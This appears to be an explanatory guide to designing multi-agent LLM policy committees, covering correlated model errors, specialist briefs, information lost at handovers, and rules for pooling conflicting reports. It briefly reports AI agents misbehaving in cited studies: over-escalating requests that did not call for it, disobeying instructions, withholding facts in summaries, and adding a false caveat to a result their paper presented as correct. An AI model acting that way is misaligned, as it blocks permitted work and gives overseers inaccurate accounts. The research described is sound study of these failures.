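| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The result is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a later article on combining expert opinions, credits them with an algebraic formula for the problem. Survey statisticians use the same formula to correct for similarity among respondents, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from language models.

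The formula assumes that all the specialists have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. It gives only a rough summary if one specialist is far more accurate than the rest, or if two are near-copies and a third stands apart. It also leaves out constant bias. If all ten specialists overstate every harvest by half a tonne per hectare, *v* and *r* don't change, and the bias remains in the average.

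The formula also applies only where specialists judge the same thing. A water specialist and an agronomist mostly answer different questions, so each can add findings the other never looked for. For example, the five specialists in Coburn and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.648, which by the formula makes them equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Yet the panel found 60.7 percent of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.1 percent for one agent and 53.7 percent for 35 repeated answers from the same model.

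That comparison somewhat favours the panel, because the majority vote used to combine the 35 answers would have dropped unusual suggestions. The panel's longer lists could also contain more mistakes. On all five models from outside the Qwen family, a smaller share of the listed diagnoses was correct. Still, a panel of similar agents can widen a search. A chair can use it to collect possible effects of a policy, but shouldn't treat agreement among its members as strong confirmation.

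### How much today's models overlap

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same one of three wrong options 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. This overlap was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

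In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Five of them were already equivalent to about 2.0. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Restricting the panel to the best model from each family reduced it to the equivalent of 1.9 independent models, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

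Newer models follow the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. But they were much less accurate, and a policy team shouldn't swap accurate specialists for much less accurate ones just to make their errors less correlated.

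These figures come from short questions with an answer key and may not carry over to policy reports. Overlap varies a lot even between tasks of the same kind. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on optimisation problems and found correlations from −0.45 on a molecule-design task to 0.50 on a route-planning task. A team that wants to know the overlap in its own committee has to measure it on questions like those the committee will answer. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilised after about 200 questions.

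Copies of one model can also make similar choices when no answer is right or wrong. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, agents had to make something impressive, and more than half chose a compiler or a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

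The agents in these tests had nearly the same instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety from agents with different backgrounds. A committee's specialists have different briefs, but in a design like EarthLink's they all read the same climate report, and the chair is another copy of the same model. Five runs of the selection step could therefore all leave out the same field, which is a good reason to have a person check the list.

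### Buying real difference

Giving specialists different documents is usually the easiest way to make their analyses really differ. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems, reports that agents with separate evidence avoid herding and revise their forecasts more substantively than agents who all read the same material. However, finding good sources for each field takes time, and dividing the documents risks scattering facts that belong together, which led to worse decisions in Anthropic's tests. A chair can limit this risk by giving every specialist the same core documents, such as the climate report and the population forecast, and adding others specific to each field.

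Adding a tool such as a crop model costs more than adding a specialist with a new title, because someone has to connect the tool and check that it suits the region's soils and crops. But a crop model gives the agronomist a figure that doesn't come from a language model's training, so its errors should have different causes from the language model's. Where a good crop model exists, it is probably the better use of money.

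A second or third language model will have been trained differently, but it also needs another contract, another data-protection review and another set of prompts to test. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 42.2 to 59.7 percent when each subject went to the model with the best record in that subject instead of a random model. Random assignment is a weak baseline, since it can send a biology question to a mathematics model. Still, the result shows that a team should test models on each field before assigning them.

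The most accurate models don't always make the best group. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with the five or seven most accurate models from a pool of 32 and replaced at most two. The right replacements raised one measure of the panel's effective size by 25 to 56 percent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though they ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy. Li and colleagues chose the replacements on the same questions they used for scoring, so a team should expect a smaller gain on new questions. In forecasting, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) similarly found that a program that learned to combine 15 models gave more weight to those with independent errors than to those with the best individual records.

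Mixing in weaker models can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. On one test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On another test, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

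People are the most expensive members to add to a committee and probably the most independent. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators on the tasks where nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent models. A ministry that can afford one human expert should assign that person to the field where a mistake would do the most harm.

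Ten copies of one model with a correlation of 0.65, near the value that Coburn and colleagues measured, are roughly equivalent to 1.5 independent specialists. Three different models with a correlation of 0.4, near Kohli's average, are roughly equivalent to 1.7, with less than a third as many reports. The correlations come from different tasks, so a team shouldn't rely on the exact figures, but they suggest spending on different models before more copies.

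One specialist for each field that could change the decision is enough to start with. For many questions, that will mean four or five specialists rather than EarthLink's ten. If the decision depends heavily on one field, the chair can ask for a second report on it from a different model with different documents.

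## Writing the briefs and getting usable reports back

After choosing four or five specialists, the chair has to write a brief for each one. A specialist sees only its brief and the accompanying documents, so it has to guess whatever the chair leaves out. If two specialists guess differently, their reports may seem to disagree about, say, farming near Moscow when they have only answered different questions.

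### What a brief has to settle

Anthropic's engineers, whom Willison quotes, concluded from their work on its research system that a lead agent should give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that when the instructions were less detailed, sub-agents repeated each other's work or left gaps.

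That list is enough for collecting facts. A committee's chair also has to compare the answers, so its briefs should settle more:

- the question, and which nearby questions belong to other specialists;
- the region, the period and the emissions scenario;
- the baseline against which the specialist judges "better" or "worse";
- the evidence it may use, and how to mark a claim that rests only on the model's general knowledge;
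- the units;
- the form and length of the answer;
- the caveats to state with each finding;
- the facts that would change the verdict.

The baseline is easy to forget because "better" looks like a complete answer without one. Climate software such as the simulators in *TerraBench* (2026), which cover areas such as crops, buildings, roads and health, can compare a scenario with a baseline under matched assumptions. The simulators return each result with a record of its origin and any warnings from the run, which is a good pattern for a specialist's report too.

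The last item on the list helps the chair connect the reports. If the agronomist writes that its verdict would flip with 10 percent less summer rain, the chair knows which figure to look for in the water specialist's report.

If the report form is strict, specialists may fail to follow it. *MASLab* (2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on the fairly small model Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of three tests, more than half of the failures came from output in the wrong format rather than wrong answers. Larger models probably make fewer formatting errors, but the form should still be short, and the software should send a malformed report back instead of dropping it.

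### A poor brief and a better one

Here is a brief that a chair might write for the Moscow question:

> You are an agricultural scientist. Assess the impact of climate change on agricultural development in the Moscow Region from 2041 to 2060. State whether it is positive or negative.

The brief gives a topic, a place and a period, and a model would answer it fluently. But suppose, with invented figures, that farms in the region recently harvested 3.0 tonnes of wheat per hectare. By 2050, better varieties would raise that to 3.6 tonnes in an unchanged climate, but only to 3.3 tonnes in the projected climate.

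The agronomist compares 3.3 with the past harvest of 3.0, reports a gain of 10 percent and gives a positive verdict. A food-security specialist with an equally loose brief compares 3.3 with the 3.6 that farms would have harvested without the warming, reports a loss of 8 percent and gives a negative verdict. Both specialists expect the same harvest, but the chair records a disagreement between experts, and a ministry may pay for more research to settle it.

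A better brief takes a few more minutes to write:

> - Question: How will the projected climate affect the yield of rain-fed winter wheat? Other specialists cover river water, soils and farm labour.
> - Region: Moscow Region, excluding the city of Moscow.
> - Period and scenario: the average for 2041–2060 under SSP2-4.5 (intermediate emissions).
> - Baseline: the yield in the same years, with the same varieties and methods, if the climate stayed as it was in 1995–2014. "Better" means a higher yield than this.
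> - Evidence: the attached climate report, published field trials and published crop-model studies. Name the source of each figure. Mark anything based only on general knowledge.
> - Units: tonnes per hectare, and percentage change from the baseline.
> - Answer: a central estimate, a range, a verdict (better, worse or no clear change) and up to 300 words of reasons.
> - Caveats: for each finding, state the place and period the data cover, the sample size and whether the result is provisional. List every finding that points against your verdict.
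> - What would change the verdict: name the fact, and the threshold if there is one.
> - Limits: do not recommend a policy. If an instruction is unclear, say how you read it. Add anything important that this brief leaves out.

With this baseline, both specialists would report the loss of 8 percent. The brief won't remove real conflicts, and it shouldn't. But the agronomist now has to estimate the yield of rain-fed wheat, which means weighing the longer growing season against the water stress instead of reporting on the season alone.

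The better brief is also much narrower. It covers only wheat, which is one part of agricultural development, so a chair that needs information about potatoes or dairy farming has to ask for it. The final line lets the specialist object if the chair has picked the wrong crop.

### What gets lost between agents

Even a specialist with a good brief may find an important fact and leave it out of its report. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured how often this happens. Their agents checked a simulated bank's customers against rules on money laundering and sanctions. Li and Wang built 100 cases from five scenarios in which a single detail could reverse the correct action. For instance, if a holding company's stake fell from 26 to 24 percent, the agent had to treat the customer differently.

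The study compared three arrangements. In the first, one agent handled the whole case. In the second, a pipeline of three agents handled intake, research and decision, and each saw only the previous agent's summary. In the third, which is the closest to a committee, a coordinator assigned work to sub-agents with limited tools and saw only their written reports. All three arrangements had the same tools overall and the same rulebook.

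Li and Wang then looked at the facts that should have determined the outcome. They counted a fact as lost if an agent had found it but it was missing from every handover on the way to the agent that made the decision. These are the results for cases in which the fact had to cross two handovers:

| Arrangement | Facts lost, Qwen2.5-32B | Facts lost, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
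| Pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Coordinator and sub-agents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The zeros for the single agent are true by definition, since it hands nothing over, though it could still ignore a fact it had found. Comparing the two models is more useful, because it suggests that most of the loss comes from poor summaries and that a better model writes better ones. Both models are well behind today's, so a current committee may lose fewer facts than even GPT-4.1 mini did. That should be checked, because even one lost fact in 18 could matter in a policy assessment.

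The losses led to both missed risks and false alarms. In one scenario, the missing fact was a hidden owner of the customer's company, and the bank failed to check that person. In another, a customer shared a name with a politician but had a different birth date and nationality. The Qwen sub-agents left out this mismatch in 14 of the 16 runs in which they had found it, and the coordinator then treated an innocent customer as a risk. A policy chair could likewise miss a danger, or raise an alarm over one that a specialist had already ruled out. The model brief therefore asks for caveats and for findings that point against the verdict.

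Li and Wang also say the coordinated arrangement was better at finding relevant facts, but they base this on Qwen. GPT-4.1 mini did worse with a coordinator, finding 18 facts in the cases counted in the table, compared with 27 as a single agent. The test was very hard for these models. Only 8 of 596 runs ended in a correct decision within the rules, and nearly half ran out of steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that facts get lost at handovers, but it provides little evidence about which arrangement makes better decisions.

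An earlier and larger study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), found far less withholding of information. It sorted the failures in 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, and withholding information made up only 0.8 percent of them. Disobeying the task instructions made up 11.8 percent, drifting off the task 7.4 percent, failing to ask for clarification 6.8 percent and ignoring another agent's input 1.9 percent.

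The difference may come from how the systems share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems in the earlier study shared a workspace, where an agent can often see what another left out of a message. EarthLink's chair has only the reports. The 2026 paper also lists "scope distortion" among the failures of agents without a shared workspace, and treats it as a sharper form of disobeying instructions.

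A specialist on a committee often has no way to ask the chair about an unclear instruction. Letting it send the chair one round of questions before it starts would fix that. Where the software doesn't allow questions, the specialist can at least write down how it interpreted the instruction.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a classification with four types of handover failure, all of which could easily happen when a committee studies the area near Moscow. The chair might forget to attach the rainfall figures (data gap). "The region" might mean the surrounding countryside in the brief and the city in the report (referential drift). A range of 2 to 9 percent might come back as 9 percent (signal corruption). The chair might ask for a crop simulation from a specialist with no crop model (capability gap).

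Telling agents that their reports matter isn't enough. Li and Wang's prompts already told every sub-agent that the coordinator would receive only its report. They suggest specifying in advance what a summary must contain, but they didn't test this.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends short summaries when the task has clear criteria for what to extract. In its example, an agent reads a customer's full order history and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. But a policy specialist can't always tell which of its caveats will matter to another field, so it should save its notes and source passages where the chair can open them if two reports clash. This keeps the notes out of the chair's context window until the chair needs them.

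### Assigning the parts or letting specialists call on each other

In EarthLink, the chair assigns every part at the start and the specialists never communicate. In *BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the chair picks only the first specialist to contact. After that, any agent can write to any other, marking its message as a discussion, a challenge, guidance or a request for explanation. The chair has no tools of its own. When an agent writes to the chair, it reads the shared messages, looks for disagreements and missing evidence, and either asks for more or writes the answer.

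To test the value of this freedom, Peng and colleagues replaced the chair with a manager that divided up the task, and stopped the specialists from writing to each other. Accuracy fell from 79.0 to 72.0 percent on a test of mathematics with images, from 76.0 to 71.5 percent on visual puzzles and from 69.5 to 68.0 percent on graduate-level science questions. The last drop is a difference of three questions, as each test had 200. The manager also had a different prompt, so the loss of conversation between specialists may not explain the whole drop.

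The full system also beat a single agent with the same tools by an average of 5.8 percentage points over 12 tests. The gains were largest where another agent could check the intermediate steps, such as in arithmetic puzzles and questions that combine facts from several articles. There was no such gain on visual puzzles. In a policy assessment, another agent can check some steps, such as whether the agronomist used the right rainfall figure, but it can't check the assessment's judgement about farming in 2050 in the same way.

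A follow-up question can fix a specialist's mistake, but a chair that keeps questioning a sound report may end up adding a false caveat. Both happened in one of the paper's examples, which asked for the probability that a triangle joining three random corners of a regular polygon with an odd number of sides contains the polygon's centre. The coding specialist's first formula was wrong, and when the chair asked for an explanation, the specialist replaced it with the right one. The two agents then continued for nine more steps and wrongly concluded that the formula fails for a polygon with three sides, because they thought a triangle's centre isn't inside it. Peng and colleagues present the final answer as correct, but it contains this false exception.

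Asking again also doesn't help if the chair can't check the reply. On a chemistry question, the specialist with web search wrongly stated that a molecule had a particular symmetry and described the other options only as possibilities. The chair couldn't search, so it chose the answer stated most confidently. Requiring a named source in the brief reduces this risk only if someone can open the source.

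The chair has good reasons to keep specialists apart at first. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated the probability of events. In one, a minority view collapsed when the other agents criticised it. In another, agents that were supposed to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. If the agronomist and the water specialist have already talked, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. Conversation also takes up time and attention, and Anthropic's early sub-agents distracted each other with too many updates.

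But keeping them apart also has a drawback. In the same paper, a pipeline gave a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Planning everything first can also create unnecessary work. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of delegating on 166 office and research tasks, 77 of which one agent could handle efficiently alone. When they required a plan before any work began, the main agent delegated too much. The best practical version had specialised sub-agents and let the main agent decide when to use them.

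With that version, delegation improved results for most of the open-weight models, at a higher cost, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than they did alone. The tasks mostly required finding data and producing files, so the results are better evidence about a committee's research than about its judgement.

A mixed arrangement seems best for a policy committee. The chair assigns the parts and collects a first report from each specialist before any of them sees another's. The specialists can then ask each other for facts, such as how much irrigation water there will be in July, in messages the chair can read. They shouldn't ask for each other's verdicts. If a specialist revises its report, it should name the new fact behind the change, and the chair should keep the first version.

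### Judging one field or recommending a decision

The model brief tells the agronomist not to recommend a policy, because the agronomist hasn't seen the budget, the water forecast or the views of the people affected. If it writes "approve the irrigation scheme", it is guessing about all three. The chair may then count the specialists' recommendations as votes, although no specialist knew the whole question.

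A specialist often knows how much a finding matters. A hydrologist who finds that the river will run dry in most summers should also report that an irrigation scheme would fail, rather than leave the chair to work that out. The chair could miss it if the report gave only a verdict for the field, such as "water: worse".

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested specialist prompts that asked for a recommended decision and prompts that forbade one. The cases came from reports on aviation accidents, transport safety and emergencies. In each case, somebody makes a request, and the system has to cooperate, refuse or escalate the request to a higher authority. Three specialists checked for one problem each: broken rules, hidden harm or a need for outside approval. In the standard version, each specialist returned a label for its own field, a recommended decision and a reason. In the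 other version, each returned only the label and the reason, with the instruction "Do not recommend Responder Agent's final action."

Removing the recommendations cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's escalation of cases that didn't call for it from 23.7 to 15.5 percent, but the model was less accurate overall than when the researchers removed one of the specialists instead. Microsoft's Phi-4 still escalated too often. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B escalated more, and its decisions became less consistent. Because the results varied by model, a team should test both prompts with its own.

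As a starting point, each specialist could judge only its own field and state any condition that would rule an option out. A hydrologist, for example, might write "the scheme fails if July flow falls below this level, which I expect in six years out of ten". The chair can then see how serious the finding is and check the condition against the other reports.

### How a leading brief biases the report

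A language model continues from the text it receives, including any assumptions in that text. Suppose the chair writes, "Explain how a longer growing season will benefit farming near Moscow." The agronomist will probably find some benefits and describe them accurately, but leave out droughts, pests and late frosts because the chair didn't ask about them. If the chair asks only about risks, the report will be biased the other way. The chair can also bias a report less obviously, by mentioning a first impression or attaching studies from only one side.

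One chair writes all the briefs, so an assumption it makes can reach every specialist. Five reports may then agree because the specialists started from that assumption, and the chair is likely to take their agreement as confirmation of it.

Sheshanarayana and Magar provide some evidence on how much wording matters. They wrote every request in four ways without changing the facts. In one case, a pilot who lacked the required night training on an aircraft type received an order to fly passengers in it that evening. The neutral version told the pilot to take the flight. The other three added urgency, the chief pilot's authority or an appeal to help the team.

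Averaged across eight models, a single agent gave the same decision for all four wordings in 84 percent of cases. With three specialists and a final decision-maker, the figure fell to 73 percent, even though the specialists had instructions to ignore urgency, authority and social pressure unless the facts changed.

These wordings put pressure on the agent but don't presuppose an answer, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of leading briefs. The researchers also ran each version only once, so some decisions might have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. Average accuracy hardly differed between the wordings, which suggests that many of the changes cancelled out. But a ministry that asks its question once could still get a wrong answer because of how the brief was worded.

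The chair should ask for effects in both directions and leave its own expectations out of the brief. Whoever checks the list of fields can read the briefs at the same time. For the field that matters most, the team can run the brief again with the opposite slant, using the same documents. If the specialist's verdict changes with the slant, the evidence wasn't strong enough to settle the question, and the chair shouldn't present either verdict as a finding.

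## Choosing a rule for merging conflicting reports

Good briefs prevent some conflicts between reports, but not all. The chair can settle the rest by taking a vote, averaging, giving more weight to specialists with a better record, letting the specialists argue, or looking for more evidence. Which method makes sense depends on what the specialists disagree about.

### Four kinds of conflict

- Scope or definitions: the specialists have answered different questions. In the wheat example, averaging the reported gain of 10 percent and loss of 8 percent would give a gain of 1 percent, measured against no baseline at all.
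- Facts: one report puts the region's irrigated land at 20,000 hectares and another at 60,000. Somebody probably has a record that settles it.
- Forecasts: the specialists have the same question and the same facts but give different probabilities.
- Values: the specialists expect the same results but disagree about whether they are worth having, such as a larger harvest at the price of a drier river.

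The chair should check for these in the order listed, because a difference in baselines or rainfall figures can easily look like a difference in forecasts.

EarthLink's agronomist reports a longer growing season as a benefit, while its environmental scientist warns of water stress. This is a conflict of scope. Neither specialist contradicts the other, so a vote between them would not resolve it.

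The chair should ask both specialists the same question, such as whether the yield of rain-fed wheat will rise. If they still disagree, they may be using different rainfall figures, which is a conflict of fact. If their figures match, the conflict is between their forecasts. The specialists might also agree that an irrigation system would save the harvest and dry out a river, and disagree only about whether to build it. No merging rule can settle that disagreement, and the choice belongs to the ministry.

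### The same three numbers under different rules

Suppose three specialists estimate the probability that, by 2050, a river near Moscow will be too low in a typical July to supply a planned irrigation scheme. They answer 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7.

A majority vote turns each answer into yes or no and predicts a shortage by two to one. It ignores how sure each specialist was, so answers of 0.01, 0.51 and 0.51 would give the same result.

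The linear pool is a weighted average of the specialists' probabilities. If specialist *i* gives probability *pᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is the sum of all the *wᵢpᵢ*. With equal weights, the pooled probability is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.47.

The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With equal weights, the calculation is:

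- shortage: the cube root of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7, which is 0.348;
- no shortage: the cube root of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, which is 0.476;
- pooled probability of a shortage: 0.348 / (0.348 + 0.476), or about 0.42.

The logarithmic pool is equivalent to averaging the specialists' log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this perhaps the most natural way to see the rule, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains why. A forecaster who starts at 50 percent and updates correctly adds or subtracts some log-odds for each piece of evidence, so the pool averages the amount of evidence each forecaster claims to have.

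Getting from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a lot of evidence, so a specialist who is nearly certain has a strong pull on the result:

| Rule | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.01, 0.6 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | shortage | shortage |
| Median (middle answer) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.42 | 0.25 |

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5 have a logarithmic pool of about 0.03 and a plain average of 0.25. If one forecast is exactly 0, the logarithmic pool is 0 whatever the other forecasts are. That's reasonable if the specialist who gave the 0 has proof, but a language model can be certain and wrong. A chair that uses this rule should limit probabilities to a range such as 0.02 to 0.98, unless the specialist can justify a more extreme one.

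The logarithmic pool's result also depends on how the brief divides the outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* pools two forecasts of three outcomes, one of 60, 36 and 4 percent and the other of 75, 5 and 20 percent, giving the first outcome 75 percent. If the forecasters had treated the other two outcomes as one, the same pool would have given the first outcome 68 percent. The linear pool gives it 67.5 percent either way. A chair that uses the logarithmic pool therefore has to fix the categories before anyone answers.

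Philosophers disagree about when each pooling rule is justified. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling may be defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. They think geometric (logarithmic) and multiplicative pooling can both be justified as ways of getting at the truth, depending on what information the forecasters have.

When specialists agree, the right merged probability depends on whether they used the same evidence. Suppose two specialists start at 50 percent and each reaches 70 percent. If they read the same study, the merged probability should still be 70 percent. If each found independent evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, a probability of about 84 percent. The linear and logarithmic pools would both give 70 percent in either case. Specialists that run on the same model and read the same climate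 report are closer to the first case, so averaging is the safer choice.

The chair can keep a range of values instead of producing a single number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, covers imprecise probabilities, which allow this.

### Weights earned on test questions

So far, every specialist has had the same weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model (1991) instead weights experts by how well they do on a test. The analyst asks them seed questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. Each expert answers every question with a low, a middle and a high value, which in their judgment have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

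With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the expert's stated probabilities were right. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be safe by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is proportional to

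calibration score × information score

and drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions, then applies the weights in a linear pool.

*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used this method on a policy question. The facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, and the experts then forecast future changes. A committee studying the Moscow region could use seed questions about past harvests and river flows.

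It takes many seed questions to tell good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites earlier work by Bolger and Rowe, who doubted that ten seed questions were enough and calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Equal weights at least avoid errors in estimating weights.

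Related seed questions provide less information about an expert than the same number of unrelated ones. If five questions cover rainfall in neighbouring districts during one drought, a single surprise can make a good expert get all five wrong. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that sets of 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies contained as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. In simulations with related questions, the standard test rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5 percent.

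The best-known evidence for the method may also be too favourable. Across 45 studies, Cooke and Goossens compared the method with equal weights and with relying on the single best expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they measured success on the same seed questions used to set the weights, so the comparison may not show how well the weights work on new questions.

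*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts the idea to language models by replacing Cooke's two scores with a simpler one, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. In the paper's standard setting, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gives every right answer a probability of 0.9 has a geometric mean of 0.9. If it instead gives one of ten right answers a probability of 0.001, the mean falls to 0.46, so one confident mistake roughly halves the model's weight.

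Zheng and Zhang combined seven models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, and set separate weights for each subject. The weighted panel got 87.8 percent right, compared with 84.2 percent for a majority vote and 83.8 percent for equal averaging, but the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88.0 percent alone. The panel made fewer confident mistakes, giving a wrong answer more than 70 percent probability on 1.8 percent of questions, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude. Equal averaging made confident mistakes about as rarely, so averaging probably produced that benefit, while the weights restored the accuracy lost by including weaker models.

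The weights helped most when some members performed poorly. In one test, the researchers combined three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, the accuracy of a majority vote fell to 71.6 percent. Giving each member one weight for all subjects raised accuracy to 84.7 percent, and separate weights for each subject raised it to 88.9 percent.

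Giving each model a separate weight for each subject requires more test questions. With five questions per subject, separate weights did slightly worse than one overall weight per model (85.9 against 86.5 percent), and with 50 they did slightly better (87.4 against 86.8 percent). Asking an AI specialist 50 questions is easy, but the model may have seen the answers in training. The safest questions are about events after its training ended, such as last summer's harvest, and there won't be many of those. Weighting doesn't help if only one specialist has answered a question.

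*Roundtable Policy* (2025) gives the merging agent each member's track record as text instead of calculating a weighted average. Language models grade the members' past answers, and the system keeps a table of average scores with margins of error. In an example about metals, the merging agent receives average scores of 85.9 for ChatGPT, 72.1 for Llama and 67.3 for Gemini, and uses them to write a combined answer. This is closer to what a chair does because it works on paragraphs as well as probabilities.

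*Roundtable Policy* reports an average gain of 13 percent over single models on science questions. Its lead over the best other method of combining models was much smaller. In one mechanics category, it scored 87.6, compared with 87.5 for a system that passes answers through layers of models. In biology, it scored 47.6, while the layered system scored 53.5 and a simple vote scored 50.9. Most of the single models had scored close to 50 in biology, so the merging agent had little basis in their records for preferring one over another. Language models also graded the answers, so the gains may partly reflect writing that such models tend to score highly.

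### Voting or debating

A chair could also let the specialists read each other's answers and revise their own. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much this adds to a simple vote. Five copies of a small language model answered questions from seven benchmarks and then debated for two, three or five rounds. In one arrangement, each copy saw all the others' answers, and in another, a central agent combined the answers after each round.

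| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Open debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The central agent's result is some evidence against using a chair, though with Qwen most of the loss came from arithmetic, where the central agent got 43 percent right and the vote got 99 percent. On medical and common-sense questions, Qwen's central agent did slightly better than the vote. Llama's central agent did worse than the vote on every benchmark. These are small models, and a current model acting as chair should be much better at arithmetic.

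Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why debate might not help. Suppose an agent's belief in the right answer is like a count of 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. It then sees five answers from agents that each have a 60 percent chance of being right. On average, three of the five will be right, which brings the count to 9 out of 15, still 60 percent. Any one debate may push the agent towards or away from the truth, but its expected belief doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

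Voting, by contrast, magnifies a small advantage. If the right answer is each agent's most likely answer and the agents err independently, a large enough group will almost always choose it. Copies of one model don't err independently, so they are equivalent to only a few independent voters, and adding more copies soon stops helping. If their most likely answer is wrong, voting makes the group choose it more often than a single copy would.

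The martingale argument assumes that agents count each other's answers without judging the reasons. If a specialist says "you used the June figure for July", its colleague can check the claim, and the colleague's belief should improve on average. In the experiments, though, average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. In one test that resembles a committee, agents with different professional roles answered medical questions, and two rounds of debate reached 84.2 percent accuracy, against 82.4 percent for a vote. With a different set of roles on school mathematics, debate reached 80.3 percent, against 93.7 percent for a vote.

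### How compromise dilutes an expert

Debate also works poorly when one member knows much more than the others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave four agents four rounds of discussion and then took a majority vote. In one exercise, the team had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent had the expert reasoning behind NASA's ranking. Even when the researchers told the team who the expert was, its ranking had 82 percent more error than the expert's. In a similar exercise about a yacht fire, it had 59 percent more. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

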